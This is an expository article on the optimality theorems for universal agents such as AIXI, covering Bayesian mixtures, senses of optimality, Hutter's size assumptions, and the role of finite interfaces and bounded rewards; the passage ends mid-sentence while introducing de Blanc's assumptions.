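# Size, exploration and lifetime assumptions in optimality theorems for universal agents

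## Universal agents and the senses in which they are optimal

A universal agent is a mathematical model of an agent that must act well in an environment it does not know. The model assumes only that some computer program could generate the environment's behaviour. The best-known universal agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI combines two older theories. Sequential decision theory works out the best actions for an agent that knows the probabilities of their consequences. Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction handles data from an unknown source by giving simpler explanations more weight. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but it serves as an ideal. Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024) call it the "theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior" in *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*. How much that description means depends on what mathematicians have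 proved about AIXI, and they have used the word "optimal" in several senses that are easy to confuse.

### Actions, percepts and histories

In each cycle $t$, the agent sends an action $a_t$ from a set $A$ to the environment, which returns a percept $e_t$ from a set $E$. The sets $A$ and $E$ together form the agent's interface. A percept is a pair $(o_t, r_t)$ of an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent aims to collect as much reward as it can. The interaction stops after $m$ cycles, where $m$ is the agent's lifetime. For an agent that plays chess, the action could be a move, the observation the opponent's reply, and the reward 1 at the end of a won game and 0 at all other times.

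The history $h_{<t} = a_1e_1\ldots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$ is the sequence of all actions and percepts before cycle $t$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history. An environment is a rule that assigns probabilities to percepts. The true environment is $\mu$, and $\mu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$ is the probability of $e_t$ after the history $h_{<t}$ and the action $a_t$. A percept may depend on anything that has already happened, but not on later actions. Hutter (2003) points out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that the world may really be random, or it may be deterministic and the probabilities express partial knowledge of it. The formulas are the same in both cases.

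Most work on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, describes an environment by its current state, such as the position on a chessboard. It assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and the action. In Hutter's model, the whole history serves as the state. The model therefore covers environments where the rules change over time, where an action has consequences a million cycles later, or where the agent can't see everything that matters. But because a history only grows, no state ever occurs twice, so an agent can't learn what to do in a state by returning to it many times.

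### An agent that knows its environment

The value $V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})$ of a policy is the expected sum of the rewards $r_t + \dots + r_m$ if the agent follows $\pi$ in environment $\mu$ from the history $h_{<t}$. The optimal value $V^*_\mu(h_{<t})$ is the highest value any policy has from that history. The sum has to run over the agent's whole remaining lifetime. In chess, for example, the reward comes at the end of the game, so an agent that considered only the next cycle's reward would play very badly.

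If the agent knows $\mu$, finding the best policy is laborious but raises no difficulty of principle. The optimal value satisfies

$$V^*_\mu(h_{<t})=\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\big[\,r_t+V^*_\mu(h_{<t}a_te_t)\,\big]\;\mu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t).$$

For each possible action, the agent adds the reward in each percept that might follow to the best value attainable afterwards. It averages these sums, weighted by the probabilities of the percepts, and chooses the action with the highest average. No reward comes after cycle $m$, so the calculation starts at the end of the lifetime and works back to the present. Computer scientists call this procedure expectimax because it alternates expectations with maxima.

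Hutter calls the resulting agent AIμ, though "the informed agent" is a plainer name. By construction, no policy has a higher expected reward in $\mu$. If $A$, $E$ and $m$ are finite and $\mu$ is computable, a program can carry out the whole calculation, but each further cycle multiplies the size of the search tree by the number of actions times the number of percepts.

### Putting a mixture in place of the unknown environment

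An agent that does not know $\mu$ needs something to put in its place. A Bayesian agent starts from a class $\mathcal{M}$ of environments that it considers possible, gives each environment $\nu$ in the class a positive weight $w(\nu)$, and plans with the weighted average

$$\xi(e_1\ldots e_t \mid a_1\ldots a_t)=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w(\nu)\,\nu(e_1\ldots e_t\mid a_1\ldots a_t).$$

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines the mixture for any countable class of environments and defines AIXI as the optimal policy in that mixture. The agent becomes universal when the class contains all computable environments and the weights come from Kolmogorov complexity.

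The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal computer print $x$. A string of a million ones has very low complexity, since a short program can print it. A typical random string of a million bits has complexity of about a million, because no program much shorter than the string can print it. The complexity $K(\nu)$ of an environment $\nu$ is the length of the shortest program for its rule. Switching to another universal computer changes $K$ by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two. No program can compute $K$ exactly, though a program can approach it from above, which is why AIXI is incomputable too.

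In the universal mixture each environment has the weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, so one more bit of complexity halves the weight. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, set an equivalent definition beside this one: feed random bits to a universal machine as its program, and let $\xi$ be the probability that the machine produces the given percepts in response to the given actions. The second definition makes the learning easier to picture, and Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, explains it that way. Every program is a candidate for the environment, shorter programs count for more, and the agent drops a program as soon as its output contradicts the history. Noisy environments need no separate treatment, being mixtures of deterministic ones. (Strictly, the class is a little larger than "all computable environments". It also contains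 semimeasures, rules whose probabilities for the next percept may add up to less than one.)

AIXI is the informed agent's calculation with $\xi$ in place of $\mu$. Unrolled to the end of the lifetime, its choice in cycle $t$ is

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\;\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_t+\dots+r_m)\;\xi(e_t\ldots e_m\mid h_{<t}\,a_t\ldots a_m).$$

The rightmost part of the formula adds up the rewards in a possible future and weights the total by the probability of that future under the mixture, given what has happened so far. Moving left, the formula averages over each move by the environment and takes the maximum over each move by the agent. The maximum over $a_{t+1}$ stands to the right of the sum over $e_t$ because the agent sees $e_t$ before choosing $a_{t+1}$, and a good plan uses that information. The formula has no separate term for exploration, so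 AIXI explores only if doing so raises its expected reward under $\xi$.

### A calculation by hand

The real mixture contains infinitely many environments, but two are enough to show the mechanism. Let the agent have a lifetime of two cycles and two actions, left and right, and let its only percept be a reward of 0 or 1. In environment R, right always gives reward 1 and left always gives 0. In environment L, the rewards are reversed. Suppose the shortest program for R is one bit shorter than the one for L. Then R has twice the weight of L, and if these two environments are the whole class, their weights are 2/3 and 1/3.

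Say the agent starts with right. With probability 2/3 it receives 1. Environment L could not have produced that percept, so all the weight moves to R, the agent presses right again, and its total is 2. With probability 1/3 it receives 0. Now all the weight moves to L, the agent switches to left, and its total is 1. The value of starting with right is therefore

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 2+\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 1=\tfrac{5}{3}.$$

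Starting with left gives $\tfrac13\cdot 2+\tfrac23\cdot 1=\tfrac43$ by the same steps, so the agent starts with right. If the true environment is L, it earns one less reward than the informed agent, and a longer lifetime would not widen that gap.

The outcome is very different if the first press determines all $m$ rewards, so that each is 1 when that press is correct for the environment and 0 otherwise. Hutter calls this pair of environments HeavenHell. Starting with right has value $\tfrac23 m$ and starting with left $\tfrac13 m$, so the agent again starts with right. If left is correct, the agent collects nothing, while the informed agent collects $m$. In both versions the agent chose optimally under its mixture.

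### Comparisons from the first cycle

That last property is the first sense of optimality. By construction, AIXI has the **highest expected reward under ξ**, the universal mixture. Hutter argued in 2003 that this sense of optimality can suffice, and pointed to bandit problems, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. Statisticians assume a uniform prior over those chances, solve for the policy with the highest expected reward, and widely regard the answer as optimal. The parallel is fair, but only someone who already accepts the weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$ as the right ones will find it persuasive.

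The next sense of optimality does not use weights. A policy is **Pareto optimal** in a class of environments if no other policy has at least as much value in every environment in the class and more in at least one. AIXI is Pareto optimal, though Hutter treated this only as a necessary condition. Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

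A policy is **self-optimising** in a class if its average reward per cycle approaches the informed agent's in every environment of the class, that is, if

$$\tfrac1m V^{*}_\mu-\tfrac1m V^\pi_\mu\to 0 \quad\text{as } m\to\infty,$$

where both values start from the empty history. With the two buttons the shortfall is at most $1/m$ and vanishes. In HeavenHell it can be 1 however long the agent lives.

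**Regret** is the same shortfall before the division by $m$. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, define it as

$$R_m(\pi,\mu)=\sup_{\pi'}\mathbb{E}^{\pi'}_\mu\Big[\sum_{t=1}^m r_t\Big]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_\mu\Big[\sum_{t=1}^m r_t\Big],$$

the expected reward of the best policy for $\mu$ over the first $m$ cycles, minus that of $\pi$. Low regret means that $R_m$ grows more slowly than $m$. For a fixed policy, low regret in every environment of a class comes to the same thing as being self-optimising. The reason to speak of regret is that it can also carry a rate, and a regret that grows like $\log m$ is far better than one that grows like $m/\log m$.

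All four senses compare the agent with a rival policy over their whole lifetimes. The rival policy starts in cycle 1 with no history, so anything the agent loses early on counts against the agent.

### Comparisons from the agent's own history

Asymptotic optimality works differently. The agent lives for a while by its own policy and produces some history $h_{<t}$. The comparison is then between what it will collect from that point and what the best policy could collect from the same point. A policy is asymptotically optimal in a class if, for every $\mu$ in the class,

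$$V^*_\mu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})\to 0\quad\text{as } t\to\infty$$

on the histories that $\pi$ itself generates in $\mu$. The future is infinite here, so the values are discounted sums, in which later rewards count for less. The notion has three common versions, which differ in how the gap has to close:

- **Strong asymptotic optimality**: the gap goes to zero with probability one.
- **Asymptotic optimality in mean**: the expected gap goes to zero.
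- **Weak asymptotic optimality**: the average of the gap over all cycles so far goes to zero with probability one.

In environment R, a policy can be optimal in one of these senses but not in another. One such policy presses right except in cycles 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, where it presses left. Leike and colleagues use an example of this kind, with geometric discounting. The policy's mistakes become so rare that the average gap vanishes, and its regret grows only logarithmically. Yet the gap jumps back up by a fixed amount at every power of two, so the policy is weakly asymptotically optimal but not strongly or in mean. A second policy normally presses right, but in cycle $t$ it presses left with probability $1/t$, and it always follows such a press with a second press of left before it returns to normal. The chance of being in the middle of such a pair tends to zero, and so does the expected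 gap, so the policy is asymptotically optimal in mean. But once the first press of a pair has happened, the second is certain, and under the same discounting the gap at that point is at least a fixed amount. With probability one this happens infinitely often, so the policy is not strongly asymptotically optimal. In general, neither weak asymptotic optimality nor asymptotic optimality in mean implies the other, and a policy can satisfy either one while making bad mistakes for ever.

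In HeavenHell, whether the agent counts as optimal depends on which of the two kinds of comparison is used. After a wrong first press, the agent's value and the best attainable value are both 0 from cycle 2 onwards, so the agent is optimal in all three asymptotic versions, although its regret is $m$. Hutter thought the more lenient comparison was fairer. In 2003 he proposed following the history that AIXI produces and counting the cycles in which the informed agent would have acted differently, so that the wrong turn in HeavenHell counts as one bad decision and not as $m$ lost rewards. He reasoned that nobody deserves much blame for a single error made with too little information to avoid it. Leike and colleagues made the opposing point that once an agent is in a trap, all its actions are equally bad and therefore all optimal. Both points seem right to the extent that they answer different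 questions. Asymptotic optimality concerns whether the agent ends up knowing how to act where it is, and a proof of it puts no limit on what the agent has lost on the way there.

### Universal optimality as an expectation

Hutter's original claim for AIXI was more ambitious than most of these definitions, and less exact. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (April 2000) calls a model universal if it does not depend on $\mu$ and can solve any solvable problem and learn any learnable task. It calls a universal model universally optimal if no program can solve or learn significantly faster, measured in interaction cycles. Hutter described his main claim as "we expect AIξ to be universally optimal," where AIξ is the earlier spelling of AIXI.

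Hutter gave suggestive reasons: the model has no free parameters, the informed agent is optimal, the predictions of $\xi$ converge to those of $\mu$, and in pure prediction, where the agent's output does not influence the data, he had already proved that hardly any method can do better than the universal one. That December, in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, Hutter (2000) acknowledged a gap in the argument. The predictions converge only along the history that actually occurs, while the expectimax formula also needs the probabilities of percepts that would follow other actions. So their convergence does not guarantee that AIXI's actions converge to the informed agent's.

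The 2003 account, posted in 2007, repeated the sentence almost unchanged as Claim 9, numbered in the same sequence as the theorems but without a proof. Hutter wrote that the rest of the work was meant to define the claim more rigorously and to support it. He added that it was hard even to specify what one could expect to hold for a universally optimal system, and that nobody can prove a statement before knowing what it is. By 2012 he listed three established results: AIXI is Pareto optimal, it learns to predict correctly, and a variant of it is self-optimising. He still thought it likely that AIXI was optimal in stronger senses, one candidate being strong asymptotic optimality in every computable environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports that this conjecture failed, because for some choices of the universal prior AIXI never converges to optimal behaviour.

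Some later descriptions are more careful. The abstract of the 2024 textbook still says that AIXI "learns to act optimally in unknown environments", which, taken literally, is a claim of asymptotic optimality. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), an overview co-written by Hutter, claims only that AIXI is optimal by construction, in that it maximises expected cumulative reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. It states explicitly that AIXI does not achieve the highest reward in every individual environment.

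## The four size assumptions and the job they do

The definitions of optimality make no mention of size. They apply to an agent with two buttons and two cycles to live, and equally to one that watches the world through a camera for a century. Hutter wanted a theory of the agent with the camera. In April 2000, in a passage headed "Constants and Limits", Hutter described a universal system at least as intelligent and complex as a human being. It would receive images from a digital video camera and send images to a monitor, and only its reward might be as primitive as a single bit. He then gave the rough sizes he had in mind:

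$$\begin{array}{ccccccccc}1&\ll&\ell&\ll&t&\le&m&\ll&|A\times E|\\[2pt] 1&\ll&2^{16}&\ll&2^{24}&<&2^{32}&\ll&2^{65536}\end{array}$$

The sign ≪ means "is much smaller than". The average length in bits of one action together with one percept is $\ell$, the current cycle is $t$, the agent's lifetime in cycles is $m$, and $|A\times E|$ is the number of different action-percept pairs that the interface allows. Hutter repeated the passage almost word for word in 2003. Hutter, in *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides for a university course, attaches a few words to each relation:

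| Relation | Hutter's sizes | His gloss |
|---|---|---|
| $1\ll\ell$ | $1\ll 2^{16}$ | "The agents interface is wide" |
| $\ell\ll t$ | $2^{16}\ll 2^{24}$ | "The interface is sufficiently explored" |
| $t\ll m$ | $2^{24}\ll 2^{32}$ | "The death is far away" |
| $m\ll\lvert A\times E\rvert$ | $2^{32}\ll 2^{65536}$ | "Most input/outputs do not occur" |

### The sizes in bits and seconds

A pair that is $2^{16}$ bits long holds 8 kilobytes. That is enough for two black-and-white pictures of 256 by 128 pixels, one that the agent sees and one that it shows, so even Hutter's wide interface is narrow compared with a real camera's. For the agent with two buttons, $\ell$ is 2, one bit for the button and one for the reward.

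If a cycle takes one second, $2^{16}$ cycles last 18 hours, $2^{24}$ last 194 days and $2^{32}$ last about 136 years. At an age of $2^{24}$ cycles, the agent has lived through 256 cycles for every bit in its interface. Hutter did not expect useful actions from an agent whose age in cycles is at most $\ell$.

The papers assume only $t\le m$, which is true of every living agent, while the slides make the stronger assumption $t\ll m$. No agent can satisfy the stronger assumption in every cycle, because $t$ reaches $m$ at the end of its life. It fits an agent that has done most of its exploring and still has nearly all its rewards ahead of it. In Hutter's numbers, the agent is about half a year old and has more than 135 years to live.

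The number of possible pairs, $2^{65536}$, has 19,729 digits. An agent that met a new pair in each of its $2^{32}$ cycles would meet only a $2^{-65504}$ share of them. At a thousand cycles a second for the same 136 years, the share would still be only about $2^{-65494}$.

Hutter concluded from $m\ll|A\times E|$ that the agent will not live long enough to see every possible percept, try every possible action, or make use of exact repetitions. The relation strictly supports less than that, because it constrains only the product of $|A|$ and $|E|$. An agent with two buttons and a camera can satisfy it and still try both buttons in its first two cycles. A camera pointed at a blank wall may deliver the same picture forever, however many other pictures are possible. The conclusions are reasonable for the agent Hutter described, which has a screen as well as a camera and lives in a noisy world.

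### Exploring an interface without trying everything

The gloss on $\ell\ll t$ is that the agent has explored its interface sufficiently, and the gloss on $m\ll|A\times E|$ is that most inputs and outputs never occur. These are compatible because the first inequality compares the number of cycles with the number of bits in a pair, while the second compares it with the number of pairs.

Suppose the agent's screen has 32,768 pixels, each switching one lamp, and the camera sees all the lamps. By changing one pixel at a time, the agent can work out the wiring in 32,768 cycles, which is about nine hours at one cycle a second. By cycle $2^{24}$ it could have run the experiment 512 times. By then it would have tried a negligible share of its $2^{32768}$ actions, yet it could predict the effect of every one. For this agent, a number of cycles well above the number of bits is enough exploration.

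The example works because the effect of a picture is the sum of the effects of its pixels. If the effects of different pictures were unrelated, experience with some would not help with the rest, and the agent would have to try them all, which the chain rules out. So an agent with Hutter's sizes can explore well only if the environment has some structure that lets it generalise, and the chain alone doesn't guarantee any. Alongside the chain, Hutter also assumed that the rules of the environment are highly compressible, so that $K(\mu)$ is much smaller than $\ell t$. By cycle $2^{24}$ the agent and the environment have exchanged $2^{40}$ bits, or about 137 gigabytes, which is plenty of data about a short set of rules.

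If all pairs have the same length, there are exactly $2^\ell$ of them, and the chain becomes

$$\ell\ll t\le m\ll 2^{\ell}.$$

Hutter's numbers then satisfy $t=\ell^{3/2}$ and $m=\ell^2$, so the lifetime grows polynomially with the interface's width, while the number of pairs grows exponentially. Each extra bit of width doubles the number of pairs but requires only a little more exploration.

This also means that the relations can all hold only if the interface is fairly wide. Suppose "much smaller" means smaller by a factor of at least 256, which is the factor between $\ell$ and $t$ and between $t$ and $m$ in Hutter's numbers. Then an interface needs at least 29 bits for a lifetime to be long enough to explore and to profit from exploring, but still short compared with the number of pairs.

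### Premises and tests of usefulness

Hutter asked readers to bear the sizes in the chain in mind because he was interested only in theorems that "do not degenerate" under these limits. The chain is not a list of conditions under which his theorems hold. He wrote that he never used the limits unless he explicitly stated otherwise, and that some of his simpler models, such as those with one-bit actions and percepts, violate them.

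If a premise of a theorem is false for some agent, the theorem does not apply to that agent, and its conclusion may be false there. A test of usefulness, by contrast, comes after the proof. The reader puts in the sizes and checks what the theorem still guarantees, and a theorem that fails this test is still true.

The agent with two buttons shows how little the proofs depend on the chain. It has a lifetime of two cycles and four possible pairs, each two bits long, so almost none of the size assumptions in the chain hold. The calculation of its best first action is still correct because it uses only the definition of value and the weights of the two environments.

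Hutter did have premises about size, but they are much weaker. In 2003 he placed them directly after the chain as Assumption 6, which the passage of 2000 lacks:

- the set of percepts $E$ is finite;
- the set of actions $A$ is finite;
- rewards lie between 0 and some fixed maximum;
- the horizon $m$ is finite.

Proofs use these conditions, for instance to guarantee that a best action exists, though Hutter thought many of the theorems would still hold if he relaxed some or all of them. Assumption 6 sets no limit on how large a finite number may be. If a theorem holds for all finite sets of actions, the same proof covers a set of two buttons and a set of $2^{32768}$ pictures. The difference in size matters only for the test of usefulness.

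The lecture slides blur this distinction. Hutter adds a fifth relation to the chain, $|A\times E|<\infty$, explains it as "All spaces are finite", and then remarks that proofs never use these limits. The remark agrees with the papers for the four relations with ≪, but it does not fit Hutter's own theory for the added one, and a later slide lists finite sets of actions and percepts among the assumptions. He expects the finite sets to generalise to countable ones if the agent accepts actions that are only nearly optimal.

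The chain would make a poor premise because ≪ has no exact meaning, so a proof would first have to replace it with something more precise. The sizes also depend on how one describes the interaction. Hutter points out that any interface can in theory be reduced to a binary one by sending the bits one after another. A cycle with a pair of $2^{16}$ bits then becomes roughly $2^{16}$ cycles, the lifetime grows to about $2^{48}$ cycles, and $|A\times E|$ falls to 4. The world and the agent's abilities are unchanged, yet $m\ll|A\times E|$ now fails by a factor of about $2^{46}$. It would be odd for an agent's optimality to depend on such a choice. The chain still makes sense as a rough test for the recoded agent if one applies it to whole pictures rather than single bits.

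HeavenHell, in which the first action settles all rewards, has one-bit actions and percepts, but the counterexample is easy to extend to realistic sizes. In the enlarged version, the first bit of the first picture settles all the rewards, and noise fills the rest of the camera's view. This pair of environments satisfies every relation in the chain, and still no policy is self-optimising in both.

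### What it means for a theorem to degenerate

Hutter did not define "degenerate", but he evidently means that, at the sizes in the chain, a theorem no longer excludes anything that could happen to the agent. The simplest example is an upper bound on errors that exceeds the number of cycles in the agent's life. Such a bound is true but vacuous, because no agent can make more errors than it has cycles.

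Pure prediction offers a theorem that passes. Each prediction costs the agent a loss between 0 and 1. Let $L^\xi_n$ be the expected total loss of the universal predictor over $n$ predictions, and $L^\mu_n$ that of a predictor that knows $\mu$. Hutter gives the bound

$$L^\xi_n-L^\mu_n\;\le\;2\ln 2\cdot K(\mu)+2\sqrt{L^\mu_n\,\ln 2\cdot K(\mu)}.$$

Neither $|A|$ nor $|E|$ appears in the bound, so a wide interface does not weaken it. The guarantee is already good in the agent's first year and improves after that. Suppose that the environment's rules take 1,000 bits and that noise makes even the informed predictor lose a quarter of a point per cycle. By cycle $2^{24}$, within the first year, the universal predictor has lost at most about 109,000 points more than the informed one, or 0.65% of a point per cycle. Over the full $2^{32}$ cycles, the figure is 0.04%. These numbers are rough because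 $K$ depends on the choice of universal computer.

The known error bound is much weaker for AIXI than for the universal predictor. On a sequence without noise, the informed predictor makes no errors, and the bound above allows the universal predictor about 1,400 if the rules take 1,000 bits. For AIXI on the same kind of sequence, Hutter reports only what he calls a weak bound, of the order of $2^{K(\mu)}$ errors. Because this bound is finite, AIXI must eventually stop making errors. But $2^{1000}$ errors is far more than the number of cycles in a life of $2^{32}$ cycles, and the bound becomes vacuous for such a life once the rules take more than about 32 bits. The weakness may lie in the proof rather than in the agent, since a large upper bound does not show that AIXI makes many errors.

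Bounds that look much better can fail as well. The slides include a theorem about environments in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, with $|S|$ possible states. It concerns an optimistic agent, one that acts as if the most favourable environment still compatible with its experience were the true one. With probability $1-\delta$, the number of cycles in which this agent's value falls short of the best by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most of the order of

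$$\frac{|S|^2\,|A|}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3}\,\log\frac1\delta,$$

apart from logarithmic factors, where $\gamma$ is the rate at which the agent discounts future rewards. Computer scientists would normally welcome this result, because the bound is polynomial in the number of states and actions. With a few hundred states and a handful of actions it can be useful. But if the state is a picture of 32,768 bits and the action is another, then $|S|^2|A|=2^{98304}$, and the agent could spend its whole life far from optimal without contradicting the theorem. The bound is polynomial in the number of pictures and therefore exponential in the number of pixels.

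A theorem can also be uninformative for reasons unrelated to size. For example, AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

### Infinite time over a fixed interface

Many theorems about universal agents are statements about limits, so they contain no numbers to check. The limit is $m\to\infty$ for self-optimising policies and $t\to\infty$ for asymptotically optimal ones. $A$ and $E$ stay fixed and finite in both cases, so time eventually exceeds $|A\times E|$ and permanently leaves the range $t\le m\ll|A\times E|$.

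Such theorems can still be useful, because the agent may get close to the limit early, but the limit alone doesn't guarantee that. Strong asymptotic optimality guarantees only that for every tolerance there is some cycle after which the gap stays below that tolerance. If that cycle is number $2^{100000}$, the theorem is still true, but the agent will have died long before then. Making the sets infinite would keep $m\ll|A\times E|$ true at every finite age, but it would violate Assumption 6, which some of the proofs need.

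A theorem's conditions can also fall outside the range. One of the main positive results in the slides is that a Bayesian agent is self-optimising in the class of ergodic Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process is the kind of environment that most work on reinforcement learning assumes, one with a current state, and it is ergodic if some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability one. For an agent with a camera, the states are pictures. In $2^{32}$ cycles it can visit only a vanishing share of them, so ergodicity describes behaviour beyond the agent's lifetime. An immortal agent with a finite interface, by contrast, must meet at least one action-percept pair infinitely often, because there are only finitely many pairs.

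Hutter acknowledged this weakness in 2003, writing that theorems about asymptotic learning are often too weak to be useful in practice, although they "point in the right direction". When he discussed how far ahead AIXI should plan, he suggested that the exact horizon might hardly matter as long as it was large and simple to describe, and gave $2^{2^{16}}$ as an example. This equals $2^{65536}$, his figure for $|A\times E|$, so an agent that lived to the end of such a plan would violate the chain's assumption that $m\ll|A\times E|$.

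One way to remove the conflict is to let the interface grow with the lifetime. Hutter's sizes fit $m=\ell^2$ and $|A\times E|=2^\ell$, which suggests how to do this. As $\ell$ grows, every relation in the chain holds by a wider margin, and one can ask whether a guarantee improves or gets worse.

In the environments that Hutter calls OnlyOne, a single action always earns 1 and all others earn 0. A policy that tries the actions in turn and keeps to the first one that earns 1 has an average shortfall of at most $|A|/m$. With $A$ fixed, this goes to zero as $m\to\infty$, so the policy is self-optimising. If instead half of the $\ell$ bits in each pair belong to the action and $m=\ell^2$, then $|A|=2^{\ell/2}$ and the bound becomes $2^{\ell/2}/\ell^2$, which grows without limit even though the shortfall cannot exceed 1. In pure prediction, by contrast, the universal predictor's extra loss per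 cycle is at most of the order of $\sqrt{K(\mu)/m}$, or $\sqrt{K(\mu)}/\ell$ when $m=\ell^2$. This bound goes to zero whether the interface stays fixed or grows, provided that $K(\mu)$ grows more slowly than $m$.

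## Finite sets of actions and percepts, and bounded rewards

Hutter adopted Assumption 6, with its finite sets $A$ and $E$ and its bounded rewards, to avoid "cumbersome convergence and existence considerations". AIXI chooses the action with the highest expected reward, so the expected rewards must exist and have a maximum. They exist if $E$ is finite or rewards are bounded, and a finite $A$ guarantees a maximum.

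### Sets of actions with no best member

Suppose the actions are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and action $n$ earns $1-1/n$. Each action earns less than the next, and the rewards approach 1 without reaching it, so the maximum in AIXI's formula does not exist. With finitely many actions, the maximum always exists, because one of finitely many numbers is always the largest.

An agent with infinitely many actions can settle for an ε-optimal one, whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the least upper bound of all the values. In the example, every action from number $1/\varepsilon$ onwards qualifies. An ε-optimal action always exists if the values have a finite upper bound. If action $n$ earned $n$ instead, the values would have no such bound, and no action would be ε-optimal.

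If the agent's action in each of $m$ cycles is within $\varepsilon/m$ of the best value attainable from there, it loses at most $\varepsilon$ in total. For Hutter's lifetime of $2^{32}$ cycles and a total loss of at most 1, each action must come within $2^{-32}$ of the best. These losses are measured under the mixture $\xi$, in which the true environment $\mu$ has only a small weight $w(\mu)$. Allowing them adds at most $\varepsilon/w(\mu)$ to the regret bound in the standard proof that a Bayesian agent is self-optimising. The theorem still holds, because this term vanishes in the limit when divided by $m$. But with the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ and an environment whose rules take 1,000 bits to describe, $\varepsilon$ has to be about $2^{-1000}$ before the extra term is small within a real lifetime.

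Another solution is to assume that the set of actions is compact and that value varies continuously over it, which guarantees that an exactly best action exists. A set of actions is compact if every sequence of actions in it has a subsequence that converges to an action in the set. For example, the steering angles from −30 to 30 degrees, end points included, form a compact set. If the end points are excluded, a reward that keeps rising towards 30 degrees has no maximum. The same is true if the end points are included but the reward drops to zero at exactly 30 degrees.

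Continuity would have to be proved separately for AIXI. Programs can approximate $\xi$ only from below, and the limit of an increasing sequence of continuous functions can be discontinuous, with a drop at a single point. Using ε-optimal actions is the safer repair because it doesn't require continuity.

### Two actions and no best policy

Even an agent with two actions may have no best policy if it lives forever. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe an environment that gives a single reward of $1-1/t$, where $t$ is the cycle in which the agent first takes action 1. Without discounting, waiting one more cycle always increases the reward, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. Having infinitely many cycles to choose from has the same effect here as having infinitely many actions. With a finite lifetime, the best policy would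 be to wait until the last cycle and then take action 1.

The example is a warning about Wyeth and Hutter's more general version of AIXI, which needs no rewards. The agent assigns a utility to every possible history, including finite ones, and maximises expected utility under the universal mixture. Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which means that a long enough initial part of an infinite history determines its utility to any desired precision. A discounted sum of bounded rewards is continuous because rewards in the distant future hardly change the total. The utility function in the waiting example is not continuous, because however long the agent has waited, its final utility could still be 0 or almost 1.

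Their proof uses the finiteness of $A$ and $E$, which also makes every continuous utility function bounded. Suppose the utilities had no upper limit. Since there are only finitely many possible first action-percept pairs, the histories beginning with at least one of these pairs must also have utilities with no upper limit. We can choose such a pair, then choose a second pair in the same way, and so on. These pairs form an infinite history in which no finite beginning restricts the utility to a finite range, which contradicts continuity. So when $A$ and $E$ are finite, continuity guarantees both that a best policy exists and that expected utilities are finite.

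### Expectations over infinitely many percepts

The expected reward in a cycle is a sum over all percepts of reward times probability. If $E$ is finite, the sum has finitely many terms. If no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$, the sum can't exceed $r_{\max}$ however many terms it has. Hutter notes that either condition is enough for the expectations to exist. (A finite $E$ in fact implies bounded rewards, since each percept contains its reward.)

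If neither condition holds, the sum can be infinite or undefined. If the reward is $2^n$ with probability $2^{-n}$ for $n=1,2,3,\ldots$, every term equals 1 and the expectation is infinite. If the reward is instead $-2^n$ for odd $n$, with the same probabilities, the running total alternates between −1 and 0 and the expectation is undefined. An infinite expectation is little more useful than an undefined one, because an agent can't choose between two actions whose expected rewards are both infinite.

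As long as the rewards stay bounded, an infinite set of percepts does little damage to the theory of learning. The basis of that theory is dominance: for every computable environment $\mu$,

$$\xi(e_1\ldots e_t\mid a_1\ldots a_t)\;\ge\;c\,2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(e_1\ldots e_t\mid a_1\ldots a_t),$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. In December 2000 Hutter remarked that one can prove this even for a countably infinite set of percepts, that is, one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

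The argument is in Hutter's report of April 2000. Constructing $\xi$ requires a list of all admissible environments, but an arbitrary program may produce numbers that are not probabilities. Hutter's procedure therefore approximates each program's numbers from below, in stages. It accepts new values only if the numbers for all possible next percepts add up to no more than the number for the percepts before them. With infinitely many percepts, this check would involve an infinite sum. Hutter therefore sets the number of every percept from $t$ onwards to zero at stage $t$, so that each check covers finitely many percepts and every percept is eventually included. The procedure leaves a genuine environment unchanged, because Hutter keeps its approximations strictly below their limits, which ensures that they eventually pass each check.

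Dominance in turn limits prediction errors. In each cycle, $\xi$ and $\mu$ each give a probability to the percept that occurs. The squared difference between these probabilities, summed over all cycles, has an expected value of at most about $\tfrac12\ln 2\cdot K(\mu)$, or roughly 350 if the environment's rules take 1,000 bits. Like the loss bound for pure prediction, this bound does not depend on the size of $E$. A finite $E$ is therefore mostly a convenience for learning, at least when the percepts are countable. Continuous percepts, such as exact real numbers, would need a different definition of $\xi$, and Hutter left infinite sets in general for later study.

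### Unbounded utility

Dominance becomes a liability once utility has no upper limit, since the mixture then gives positive weight to environments that promise arbitrarily large amounts. Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, first proved this for an agent that sends a number to an unknown function and receives a number back. For such an agent, a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities exactly when it is bounded. Two years later de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to repeated interaction. He made four main assumptions:

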